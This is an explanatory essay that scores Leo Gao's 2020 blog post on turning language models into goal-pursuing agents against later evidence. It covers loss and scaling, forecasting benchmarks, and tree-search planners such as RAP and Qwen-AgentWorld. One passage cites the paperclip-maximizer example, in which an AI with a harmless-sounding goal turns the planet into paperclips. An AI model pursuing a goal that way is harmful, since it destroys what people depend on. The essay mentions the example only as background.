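# Leo Gao's 2020 "Building AGI Using Language Models", scored against later AI agents

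## What the 2020 post claimed

*Building AGI Using Language Models* is a short blog post that Leo Gao, a machine-learning researcher, published in August 2020. It describes a way to turn a language model, a program that predicts text, into a system that pursues goals in the world. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people do, though definitions vary. Gao thought his design might yield a "proto-AGI", a term he didn't define but that most naturally means an early or partial AGI. Agents built around language models came into wide use from 2023 onwards, so the post can now be checked against them.

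Gao founded EleutherAI with Connor Leahy and Sid Black in July 2020, a month before the post. EleutherAI started as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open, and is now a non-profit research institute. Gao later joined OpenAI, which made GPT-3. In November 2025 he was leading a project there on the inner workings of language models. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes that work.

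GPT-3 prompted the post. A language model is a neural network that learns, from a huge body of text, to predict the next piece of text. GPT-3 was a very large one, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) against 1.5 billion for its predecessor, GPT-2. Users typed in some text and got back a continuation, and this worked for a surprising range of tasks. In July 2020, one developer got it to write the code for a web page layout from a plain description. It also had obvious faults, which Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher with an interest in robotics, described that August in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (2020). GPT-3 could take in only a fixed stretch of text at a time, it could not learn anything that text prediction had not already taught it, and users had to search for the prompt that would bring out what it had learned. It also had "no notion of intent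 or agency".

Gao's post dates from 17 August 2020, according to the web address in his own citation entry. The other date sometimes given, 9 November 2020, is when a link to the post went up on the discussion forum LessWrong.

### From predicting text to acting

Gao began by conceding that GPT-3 is not AGI. He compared it to Deep Blue, the chess computer, and AlphaGo, the Go program, as a system that comes close to human ability in one domain and does nothing outside it. It has no memory of past interactions and cannot follow a goal, and he expected the same of any future "GPT-x", his name for its larger successors. But he considered its domain much broader than a Go board, because people write about everything and text therefore carries information about "the entire world". In a footnote, he allowed that a big enough image model could pick up the same knowledge, though it would probably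 cost several orders of magnitude more.

Gao expected that driving down prediction error would force a language model to develop a world model, because once it has spelling and grammar right, it can only get better at predicting text by getting logic, human behaviour and finally the workings of the world right. A world model is whatever lets a system predict what will happen next, including what will happen after a given action. To use it, he proposed describing a sequence of events in plain language and seeing how the model continues. On his account, the continuation approximates what the average human thinks would happen next. That can differ from what would actually happen, which matters for a planner that is about to spend money based on the answer.

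A world model only answers questions. An agent pursues a goal by choosing actions, observing the results and choosing again, and Gao listed what someone would have to add to get one:

- a goal, written in words;
- a search procedure that compares possible courses of action;
- a state, meaning a running written record of what the agent knows about its situation;
- an input module that turns web pages, screenshots or camera images into text;
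- an output module that turns a chosen action into something a computer can carry out.

Gao uses the written state to make up for the missing memory. The language model summarises each new observation, adds the summary to the record, and occasionally prunes the record to make room. To make up for the missing agency, he adds a goal and a search procedure outside the model. His main design leaves the model's training unchanged, which is the sharpest difference from Irpan, who had also noticed that GPT-3 lacked intent but guessed that changing its training to add intent would be "much, much more difficult than it sounds".

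In Gao's design, the same language model proposes actions, predicts where they lead, estimates their value, splits big actions into smaller ones, keeps the notes and writes the commands. Ordinary software passes text back and forth, runs the search and executes the commands. People now call that software a scaffold, a word Gao did not use.

### The paperclip example

To show the parts working together, Gao gave his imagined agent the goal "maximize number of paperclips". This refers to a stock example in AI safety, in which a powerful machine with that harmless-sounding goal turns the planet into paperclips.

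Gao expected that asking the model directly which action would yield the most paperclips would fail, because the model probably could not weigh all the possible consequences well enough in a single answer. So he broke the question into easier ones. First the scaffold describes the current situation and prompts the model for a list of things it could do. Then it describes a sequence of actions and asks how that would turn out. In Gao's example, the agent goes to eBay, looks up paperclips, sorts them by price from the lowest, and spends $100 on the first item. The scaffold then asks, "How many paperclips will I have?" The number the model gives is the reward for that sequence.

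The agent repeats this for many action sequences and compares them. Gao proposed using Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that tries out imagined sequences and favours the branches that score well. The search happens entirely in text, before the agent does anything on eBay. It scores each possible first step by the imagined futures that follow it, and the agent takes the step with the highest score.

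That step is likely to be vague, such as "figure out the cheapest way to buy paperclips", so the model breaks it into smaller sub-goals, such as finding the cheapest paperclips on Amazon, or into a detailed list of instructions. The model then translates an instruction into code, shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system) or a sequence of key presses, and the scaffold runs the result. The input module adds whatever appears on the screen to the written state.

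Gao did not write any of that code, and his example overlooks a problem. How many paperclips $100 buys depends on what eBay has listed that day, so a model that has never seen the listing can only guess the result of the purchase. A real agent could look at the page before deciding. Gao's design permits that, since web pages can enter as observations, but his worked example relies mainly on imagining the outcome.

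### How sure Gao was

Gao was not very confident in the idea, and he said so. He called it "more a thought experiment than something that's actually going to happen tomorrow" and wrote that "GPT-3 today just isn't good enough at world modelling". He described the assumption that larger models will develop better world models as the "biggest and most likely to be wrong" one he was making, and mentioned "a bunch of other smaller implicit assumptions" without listing them. He split the big assumption into two questions. He thought someone would "most likely" build models that predict text nearly as well as possible, but wrote that "nobody knows" how close to that limit they would have to come before the plan was practical.

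In the footnotes, Gao left open whether such a model could foresee the effects of its own outputs. He also suggested that a strong enough agent might not need an output module to affect the world, but added that agents of this kind "probably (hopefully?)" would not get that strong.

Gao concluded that the design might be the closest anyone would get to a chance to sound "the fire alarm for AGI". The phrase comes from an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In Irpan's retelling, the essay argues that AGI will never look obviously close, and that people will still be able to argue it is far away even a few years before it arrives. Gao's reason for raising the alarm was "a concrete path to proto-AGI that has a non-negligible chance of working".

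Gao wrote that the path had a non-negligible chance of leading to proto-AGI. Both 2% and 60% would fit that wording, and the claim is compatible with the path succeeding or failing. He gave no year, so the post cannot be scored as early or late. Proto-AGI also has no definition, so two people could watch the same system at work and disagree about whether it qualified.

Irpan's post, published on 18 August, one day after the date in Gao's citation, made a checkable forecast. It defined AGI as an AI system that matches or exceeds humans at almost all (95% or more) economically valuable work. Irpan gave the years by which he expected AGI at different probabilities, alongside his 2015 estimates. He revised the forecast again in January 2024.

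| Chance that AGI exists | 2015 forecast | August 2020 forecast | January 2024 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | by 2045 | by 2035 | by 2028 |
| 25% | none given | none given | by 2035 |
| 50% | by 2050 | by 2045 | by 2045 |
| 90% | by 2070 | by 2070 | by 2070 |

Irpan based his 2020 dates on "a gut feeling", so there is no reason to think he knew more than Gao did. None of the dates has arrived yet, and a single missed 10% forecast would prove little. But numerical forecasts can be scored together. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 10% likely happen about a tenth of the time, and nobody can check that when the forecast is "non-negligible". The format also made it easy for Irpan to assess his own work. In 2024 he gave himself credit for betting on scale and admitted he had been wrong about intent, because fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of chosen examples)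 had got models to follow instructions without changing the training objective.

An early commenter on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, quoted the post's opening and closing passages as a fairly concrete route from GPT-3's successors to proto-AGI, with human help. A commenter on LessWrong suggested adding models that handle images and sound as well as text, and using spoken or written feedback as a reward signal for training agents. The same commenter joked about the fire alarm, saying that if a plan works in theory but fails in practice, the theory was not good enough. The criticism is fair, because Gao credited several of the abilities his plan needed to a "sufficiently powerful" language model, so any failure can be blamed on a model that was not powerful enough.

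### What can be checked

Timing and probability are out of reach, but the post still contains five claims that later evidence can bear on.

1. Larger models will have much better world models. Everything else in Gao's post rests on this. He expected the evidence to come from models with 1 trillion, 10 trillion and 100 trillion parameters, which is about 6, 57 and 570 times the size of GPT-3.
2. Uncanny prediction of real events would be the sign that the plan may work. Gao wrote this as an if-then sentence: given such an ability, "this just might work". A useful agent could therefore turn up without the sign and not contradict him. He also set the bar oddly high. His own argument promised a model about as good at world modelling as the average person on the internet, and the average person's predictions are not uncanny.
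3. A prompted model, with no extra training, can propose actions, predict their results and put a value on them inside a tree search. This is the most specific part of the design and the easiest to test, because someone can build it and compare it with simpler methods.
4. State, sub-goals, inputs and outputs can all pass through text. Gao cared only that some way of doing this existed. Which way turned out best was, he wrote, "entirely irrelevant to our discussion".
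5. Fine-tuning is a fallback if prompting is not enough. This takes up one footnote, in which Gao also mentioned steering the large model with a smaller one. The claim has two halves: that fine-tuning would help, and that builders would need it only if "just asking nicely and providing examples" fell short.

The claims about tree search and text are about what is possible, so one solid working system is enough to support them, even if most builders chose other methods. What most builders chose does affect how well the post predicted what was coming, so a claim can be correct and still have been a poor guide. GPT-3's failures don't count against any of the five claims, because Gao said in advance that GPT-3 was not good enough.

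Each claim gets one of four verdicts. A claim is *borne out* if later measurements or working systems show roughly what Gao described. It is *partly borne out* if the main idea held, but only in narrow settings or after builders changed something he had taken for granted. It is *not borne out* if it failed a fair test with models well beyond GPT-3. It *cannot be scored* if its wording is so loose that no result could count against it, as with "non-negligible chance" and "proto-AGI".

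## Did larger models become better models of the world?

Gao expected larger models to understand the world better because of how language models learn. During training, a model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns some probability to "chocolate". The negative logarithm of that probability is the model's penalty for the word, and the average penalty over a test text is the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 1 bit per token, or 0.69 in natural-log units.

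The loss cannot fall to zero, because writers are not fully predictable. The lowest possible value is the Shannon entropy of text, for which Gao gave the standard formula:

H(X) = −E[log P(X)] = −Σ f(x) log f(x)

X is a piece of text, f(x) is the true probability that a piece x turns up, and the sum runs over all possible pieces. The entropy H is the average penalty for a predictor that knows the true probabilities. Every real model's probabilities are somewhat wrong, so its loss is higher than H. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* explains that the difference between the model's loss and the entropy measures how far its text is from human text, per token.

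### Why grammar comes before logic

Spelling and grammar affect almost every token, while a logical slip may change the odds of only a few. At first, a model therefore lowers its average loss most by learning grammar. In Gao's illustration, each stage of learning closes half the remaining gap between the model's loss and the entropy of text. Crude word-sequence statistics close 50% of the original gap, grammar another 25%, staying on topic 12.5% and logical consistency 6.25%. That leaves 6.25% for everything else, including knowledge of the world. Gao didn't measure these percentages, but they show why he expected the most interesting abilities to arrive with very small changes in loss.

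Gao goes a little too far in concluding that the last reductions in loss must come from a world model. A model can also lower its loss by learning boilerplate, writers' habits and the names of minor football players, none of which helps it predict the result of spending $100 on eBay.

In a footnote to *Building AGI Using Language Models*, Gao estimated how much GPT-3 still had to improve. People who showed off GPT-3 usually picked the best of several outputs. If one output in five looks right, picking it adds log2(5), or 2.32 bits, of information that the model lacked. Over 200 tokens, that comes to about 0.012 bits per token. Gao quoted the writer Gwern, who estimated that about one in five of GPT-3's outputs was good, and perhaps as many as one in three. At one in three, the shortfall would be about 0.008 bits per token.

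These figures are minimums, since readers overlook faults. They are also less reassuring for long texts. If each 200-token passage independently has a one-in-five chance of being right, all ten passages in a 2,000-token text will be right about once in 10 million attempts. An agent may write far more than that during one task, so a tiny shortfall per token can ruin the result unless the agent can notice and repair its mistakes.

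The bigger problem is that Gao's argument only holds at the limit. A model whose loss equals the entropy would write exactly as people do, but we can't infer from the argument what a model with a loss 1% or 5% higher can do. Gao admitted this when he asked how close is close enough. Nobody knows exactly where the limit is, either. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) recounts a proposal by Hilberg that the entropy per character keeps falling as a text gets longer, roughly as one over the square root of its length. If that continued indefinitely, the limit would approach zero.

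### One, ten and a hundred trillion parameters

Gao wanted to check his assumption at 1, 10 and 100 trillion parameters, and models have passed the first of these sizes. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), has 1.6 trillion, about nine times as many as GPT-3. The leading closed labs don't publish their models' parameter counts, so outsiders have to estimate whether any has reached 10 trillion.

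The best-known attempt to estimate the sizes of closed models is *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) by Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI. Li tested language models on 1,400 factual questions, many of them about obscure matters such as the founding year of a minor institution. A model has to store a fact like that because it can't work it out by reasoning, and earlier research suggests that networks store only about 2 to 4 bits of fact per parameter. Li fitted a line relating scores to size for open-weight models, then used it to estimate the sizes of closed ones. His first version put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters (90% interval 3.2 to 28.7 trillion), which would be almost exactly Gao's second size.

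In *Sanity-checking “Incompressible Knowledge Probes”*, two researchers reran Li's code and found that it rounded negative scores up to zero, although Li's paper said it didn't. This raised small models' scores and steepened the extrapolation to large ones. The researchers also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. After they fixed both problems, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion, though they didn't trust that number much either. Li replied that other defensible scoring choices gave estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and that "no single point estimate is honest". His revised paper gives only broad bands.

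So GPT-5.5 may be close to Gao's first size or his second, and nobody can yet report a result for a model with 100 trillion parameters. But the rerun still supported Li's finding that recall of rare facts rises steadily with the logarithm of model size. At a given size, open-weight models released between 2023 and April 2026 got no better at recalling these facts. Better training methods improved many other skills in that time, so this kind of knowledge, at least, seems to depend on size itself.

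Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, rose too. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, where guessing gives 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which left little room for higher scores. These scores fit Gao's prediction, though the later models also had more and better training data.

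Two changes have made parameter count a worse measure than it was in 2020. The first came in 2022, when *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, showed that developers had been making models too big for their training data. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat a 280-billion-parameter model trained with the same computing power, because Chinchilla was trained on several times as much text. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and GPT-5.5 on more than 10 trillion, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*.

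The other change is the mixture-of-experts design, which divides a network into many parts and sends each token through only a few of them. Such a model has two sizes, its total parameters and the smaller number used for each token. Li found that the total predicts factual recall better (it explains 67% of the variation between models, against 41% for the active count), but the active count largely determines the computation per token. With the three numbers, Gao assumed that one measure of size would be enough for both recall and computation.

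### Loss as a measure of capability

Gao's argument was about loss, and size mattered only as a way to lower it. In November 2026 OpenAI made it possible to check that directly, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pachocki argued, much as Gao had, that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He wanted labs to adopt perplexity (the exponential of the loss) as a shared measure, agree on limits, and not pass the first until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed on 30 November with an essay on such limits. They named no outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

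OpenAI measured its models' loss on its own unpublished code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and groundbreaking results in mathematics began at about 0.76. The drop of 0.08 per token from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 means that, over 200 tokens, GPT-4 gave the real text a probability roughly 9 million times as high as GPT-3.5 did.

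*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model, and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Models still became far more capable during the slow period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and credits most of OpenAI's progress in those years to later stages of training. He also warns that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during that time, which may distort the comparison.

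Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with his own company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It leaves out what models learn from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they earn rewards for good results. Developers can shift the number by changing the training mix or the test format. A cap on loss could also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of Kaplan's figures, which set the loss of OpenAI's models beside their scores on Anthropic's capability index:

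| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5, a larger model than GPT-4o, had a lower loss and scored 10 points higher, as Gao would have predicted. But OpenAI got a larger gain by training o1 to reason at length before answering, which put it 15.5 points above GPT-4o with the same loss.

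About half of the progress in open-weight models seems not to show up in text prediction. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that capability at a fixed perplexity rises 52% as fast as it does at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). He is unsure whether the same holds for closed models.

None of this gives a general answer to "how close is close enough?" OpenAI can now say that its models began producing new mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, but that number applies to one company's code, and OpenAI learned it afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

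### Predicting real events

A language model that predicts text well and stores many facts may still lack a world model. The best-known evidence that language models have world models comes from Othello. Researchers trained a network only on lists of legal moves and found that they could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* objects that a list of moves fully determines an Othello board, while nobody has shown that written descriptions determine the physical world. This is a fair objection to drawing broad conclusions from Othello. Forecasting is a more direct test, and Gao chose it when he wrote of an "uncanny" ability to predict outcomes.

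The main benchmark is ForecastBench. It only uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so a model cannot have read the answers during training, as Epoch AI notes. Some questions come from prediction markets and often concern one-off events. Software generates the others from data such as share prices and economic statistics. The benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In 2024, expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model.

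The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, with p-values for a difference ranging from 0.14 to 0.41. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, a first for any AI. In April, superforecasters still led the best AI on those questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

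Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the parity claim in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts date from a single round in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with new systems. The institute acknowledges this and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, adds that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. Of 527 forecasters, none reliably beat that price and 442 did worse. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest, but anyone could have matched them by copying the price.

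A tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus gave a similar result. In it, 173 bots, including 62 of the platform's own, forecast the answers to 297 questions about events between January and May 2026. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their answers. The combined forecast of the best bots scored −1.25 against that of the professionals (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means equal accuracy. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03. Individually, though, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot.

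The bots have more help than Gao's wording suggests. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models, so some of its accuracy comes from the search and the software. Even so, reaching the level of the best human forecasters is much more than Gao's argument required, although a system that mostly matches market prices is hard to call uncanny.

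### The average internet user

Gao expected a language model to predict roughly what the average person would. The forecasting results fit badly with that expectation, and mathematics fits it worse. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed that no mathematician had managed to prove since it was proposed in 1859. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It fills about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community confirmed that it is correct, as 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reported. Alpöge guided the approach, but says in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

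The expectation was flawed even for a model that only predicts text, because such a model has to predict what the person who wrote that particular text would write next. If a page begins like a number theory paper, the likely continuation is what a number theorist would write, not what the average internet user would. Predicting text can also be harder than writing it. A chemist reporting a measurement only has to copy it down, while a model predicting the figure has to have learned some chemistry.

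The Riemann proof shows that systems that start from a language model can exceed average human judgement. It does not show how far text prediction alone would have gone, because Claude also had later training that rewarded correct answers over likely ones. Gao's other version of the claim, that a model whose loss is close enough to the entropy of text must be about as good as the average person, still holds as a minimum.

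### Verdicts on claims 1 and 2

Claim 1, that larger models will have much better world models, is *borne out*. The support is strongest for factual knowledge, where researchers can separate the effect of size from that of better methods. Gao was less right to say that developers would achieve this "just by scaling it up", since much of the progress from 2023 to 2025 came from further training at nearly constant loss.

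Claim 2, that uncanny prediction of real events would be the sign that the plan may work, *cannot be scored*, because Gao set no threshold for "uncanny" and a plan that "just might work" is compatible with any outcome. Anyone waiting for the sign would also have waited too long, because professional forecasters were still easily beating the bots in mid-2025, when agents built on language models were already in wide use.

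## Systems that planned the way the post described

Gao's agent has to predict well and also compare the futures that would follow from different actions. For the comparison, Gao chose Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used to pick its moves. In *Building AGI Using Language Models*, he also borrowed two terms from reinforcement learning: a policy function, which suggests actions, and a value function, which estimates how much reward they will bring. AlphaGo's developers had to train both on games of Go, but Gao expected to get them by prompting a language model.

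Another advantage a Go program has over Gao's agent is that it can use the rules of Go to compute the exact board position after a move, while Gao's agent can only use the language model to predict the result of an action.

### How the search works

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of imagined futures. Each node is a situation and each branch is an action. The program repeats four phases until it has used up its budget:

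1. **Selection.** It starts at the current situation and follows the most promising branches to the edge of the tree.
2. **Expansion.** It adds new branches there. In Gao's design, the language model lists the possible actions and predicts where each one leads.
3. **Simulation.** It plays on from one of the new situations to an end point, picking actions and predicting results. This is a rollout.
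4. **Backing up values.** It carries the reward from the rollout back along the path and updates the estimated value of every action on it.

During selection, the program picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c·sqrt(ln N(s) / N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average reward so far from taking action a in situation s. N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s,a) is the number of those visits in which the program took action a. The second term is a bonus for actions that the program has rarely tried, and the constant c scales it. Without the bonus, one unlucky rollout could stop the program from ever trying a good action again.

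Suppose Gao's agent can either buy the cheapest paperclips on eBay or order from a wholesaler. The numbers in this example are invented. A reward of 1 stands for 10,000 paperclips, c is 1, and the program tries each action once before using the rule.

| Rollout | First step | Imagined paperclips | eBay: average (score) | Wholesaler: average (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | eBay | 4,000 | 0.40 | not tried yet |
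| 2 | Wholesaler | 2,000 | 0.40 (1.23) | 0.20 (1.03) |
| 3 | eBay | 3,000 | 0.35 (1.09) | 0.20 (1.25) |
| 4 | Wholesaler | 9,000 | 0.35 (1.18) | 0.55 (1.38) |
| 5 | Wholesaler | 7,000 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

After the third rollout, eBay still has the better average. But the program has tried it twice, so its score is 0.35 + sqrt(ln 3 / 2) = 1.09. The wholesaler's score is 0.20 + sqrt(ln 3 / 1) = 1.25, so the program tries it again. In that rollout the model predicts a bulk discount, and after five rollouts the agent orders from the wholesaler.

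If the real wholesaler refuses orders under $500, the agent gets no paperclips. Another 500 rollouts would not help if the model doesn't include the minimum order. They could even do harm, because a search for the highest predicted reward tends to find actions whose reward the model overestimates.

### Reasoning via Planning

The closest match to Gao's design came in May 2023, almost three years after his post. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Reasoning via Planning (RAP), which uses one language model both to suggest actions and to predict their results inside a Monte Carlo tree search. The paper refers to psychologists' work on mental models and to game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, but does not cite Gao.

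| Gao's design | RAP |
|---|---|
| Goal in words | Goal or question in the prompt |
| Model lists possible actions | Model suggests a few; in block puzzles, code lists the legal moves |
| Model predicts the result | Same model, with a different prompt, describes the next situation |
| Model estimates the reward | Model's own scores, plus a hand-written score in block puzzles |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Monte Carlo tree search |
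| Output module carries out the action | None: RAP only writes the plan |

Their main test was Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the player rearranges up to five blocks into given stacks, one block at a time. They used LLaMA-33B, Meta's 33-billion-parameter model, with no extra training. For comparison, they showed LLaMA and GPT-4 four solved puzzles and had them write out a plan step by step, without search.

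| Method | 2-step puzzles | 4-step puzzles | 6-step puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one plan | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, best of ten plans | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, one plan | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 20 rounds of search | 100% | 88% | 42% |

LLaMA barely improved with ten attempts, so RAP's lead doesn't come only from making more attempts. In one puzzle, LLaMA put the orange block on the red one, which met one goal but blocked another. RAP made the same mistake in its first rounds, then backed up and found a plan that met both goals.

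This was a good result in 2023, but RAP had help that Gao's agent would not get. Code determined which moves were legal, compared each predicted arrangement with the goal, and gave points for every condition met. Hao and colleagues tested how much each kind of score contributed. With the goal points and the probability that LLaMA assigned to each move, RAP solved 88% of the puzzles. With the move probabilities alone it solved 46%, and with the goal points alone 21%. Using only LLaMA's answer to whether a step was good, it solved 14%. Gao had wanted the model to supply the value of an action, but LLaMA was not good at judging its own steps.

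Grade-school arithmetic was a purer test, because LLaMA did all the parts itself. It broke each problem into smaller questions, answered them, and rated how useful each question was. RAP got 48.6% of the problems right after ten rounds, or 51.6% when the researchers combined the answers from all ten. Sampling ten ordinary solutions and taking the most common answer got 46.8%. The gain was small for a much more complicated method, and each round of RAP takes several calls to the model. RAP had a larger advantage on logic puzzles, where 78.8% of its proofs were fully correct, against 64.8% for step-by-step answers.

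### Language models as simulators

A computer is harder to simulate than blocks or arithmetic. In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released two models for simulating one. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes training them on more than 10 million recorded interactions between agents and software. The models read what has happened so far and the agent's next action, then write what the software will return, such as the error message from a script that runs out of memory or the screen that appears when someone taps "Buy Now".

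The models cover seven domains: tool calls, web search, the command line, software engineering, Android phones, web pages and desktop computers. To test them, the team recorded what real software returned and had another model, GPT-5.2, compare each prediction with the recording and grade it on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The team then rescaled the average grade to run from 0 to 100, so a score of 58.7 is an average grade rather than the percentage of predictions that were right.

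| Model | All seven domains | Web search | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld (397 billion parameters) | 58.7 | 37.8 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3 | 37.3 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.8 | 29.3 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3.5, the same size without simulator training | 54.7 | 30.8 | 64.4 |

GPT-5.4 came within half a point of the specialist model, which supports Gao's idea that builders could get a simulator out of a general language model by asking for one. However, the low scores for web search count against his worked example, because a model can often work out what a program will do from its code but can't work out today's paperclip prices.

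The Qwen team found two uses for its simulator, neither of which was a tree search when choosing an action. One was as a training environment. The team had the larger model invent self-consistent fictional worlds, complete with search results, and trained a smaller agent by reinforcement learning to find information in them. The agent's score on WideSearch, a test of gathering facts from the real web, rose from 34.0 to 50.3 early in training, compared with 45.6 over the same period when it trained with a live search engine. The team instructed the simulator to withhold full answers, which forced the agent to open pages and read them. On a test of multi-step tool use, training in the simulator with such instructions raised an agent's score from 32.4 to 36.1, while training without them lowered it to 31.5.

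The other use was to train a model to predict what software would return, and then let the same model act. Its success rate on command-line tasks rose from 33.3% to 39.6%, although the prediction training had included no tool use. The model's written reasoning suggests that it did better because its predictions improved. In one task, it had to get a mail server to pass messages to a mailing list. Before the training, it predicted that changing the delivery route would be enough, and it kept trying variations until time ran out. Afterwards, it predicted that the server would reject an unknown recipient before checking the route, so it fixed the list of recipients and passed. Predictions of this kind in its reasoning were right 69.9% of the time before training and 78.3% after.

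### Agents with a perfect simulator

If wrong predictions were the only obstacle, an agent with a perfect simulator should do much better. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues tested this in January 2026, in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, with nine models that handle images as well as text. The models played two grid games (Frozen Lake and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban), navigated rooms and controlled a robot arm. Before acting, they could try any action in an exact copy of the environment without affecting the actual task.

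Six of the nine models did worse on average with the simulator available, two did slightly better and one stayed the same. GPT-5 used it in 21% of tasks, and its average success rate went from 47% to 48%. Llama 4 Maverick used it in almost every task and fell from 35% to 27%. Results fell further when the researchers made simulation compulsory. Models often got stuck in loops of simulating and replanning that got them no closer to the goal. The tasks with the most simulator calls tended to go worst, though this may partly be because the models called it more when they were already doing badly.

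There were exceptions in two games where looking ahead helps. With the simulator, GPT-5's success rate rose from 77% to 89% in Frozen Lake, where a wrong step drops the player through the ice, and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban, where a badly pushed box can get stuck permanently.

These results count against letting a model decide when to simulate and how to interpret the result. They are weaker evidence against Gao's design, in which the search code makes those decisions. Qian and colleagues themselves suggest that, for questions about images, an agent should simulate several possible answers instead of checking only the one it favours. The models they tested were also fairly old by the end of 2026. The strongest was GPT-5, and they did not test Claude or Gemini.

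### Why the design did not become standard

Small errors add up over a long plan, as they do over a long text. If a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the plan, a ten-step plan succeeds with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. At 99% per step, a ten-step plan succeeds about 90% of the time, but a hundred-step plan only about 37%. In a June 2022 comment, Gao called the world model the hardest part and noted that errors accumulate over a rollout.

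The calculation underestimates success if some mistakes are harmless, and overestimates it if later steps are harder to predict. RAP did worse than a constant error rate would suggest. Hao and colleagues also tested it on the full set of Blocksworld puzzles with a larger model, Llama 2 70B. In the harder version of the test, it solved 74% of the six-step puzzles, 48% of the eight-step ones and 9% of the twelve-step ones. A 74% success rate over six steps implies about 95% per step, which would give 54% over twelve. Longer puzzles also have many more possible plans, and RAP still had only ten rounds to search them.

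In most computer tasks, the agent can look at the real screen after each step, which corrects any error in its prediction before it makes the next one. This usually takes less computation too. A search with 20 rollouts of five steps each, at two model calls per step, needs 200 calls before the agent acts. Predicting the result first makes more sense when a real attempt is slow, expensive or impossible to undo, such as sending $100 to a stranger.

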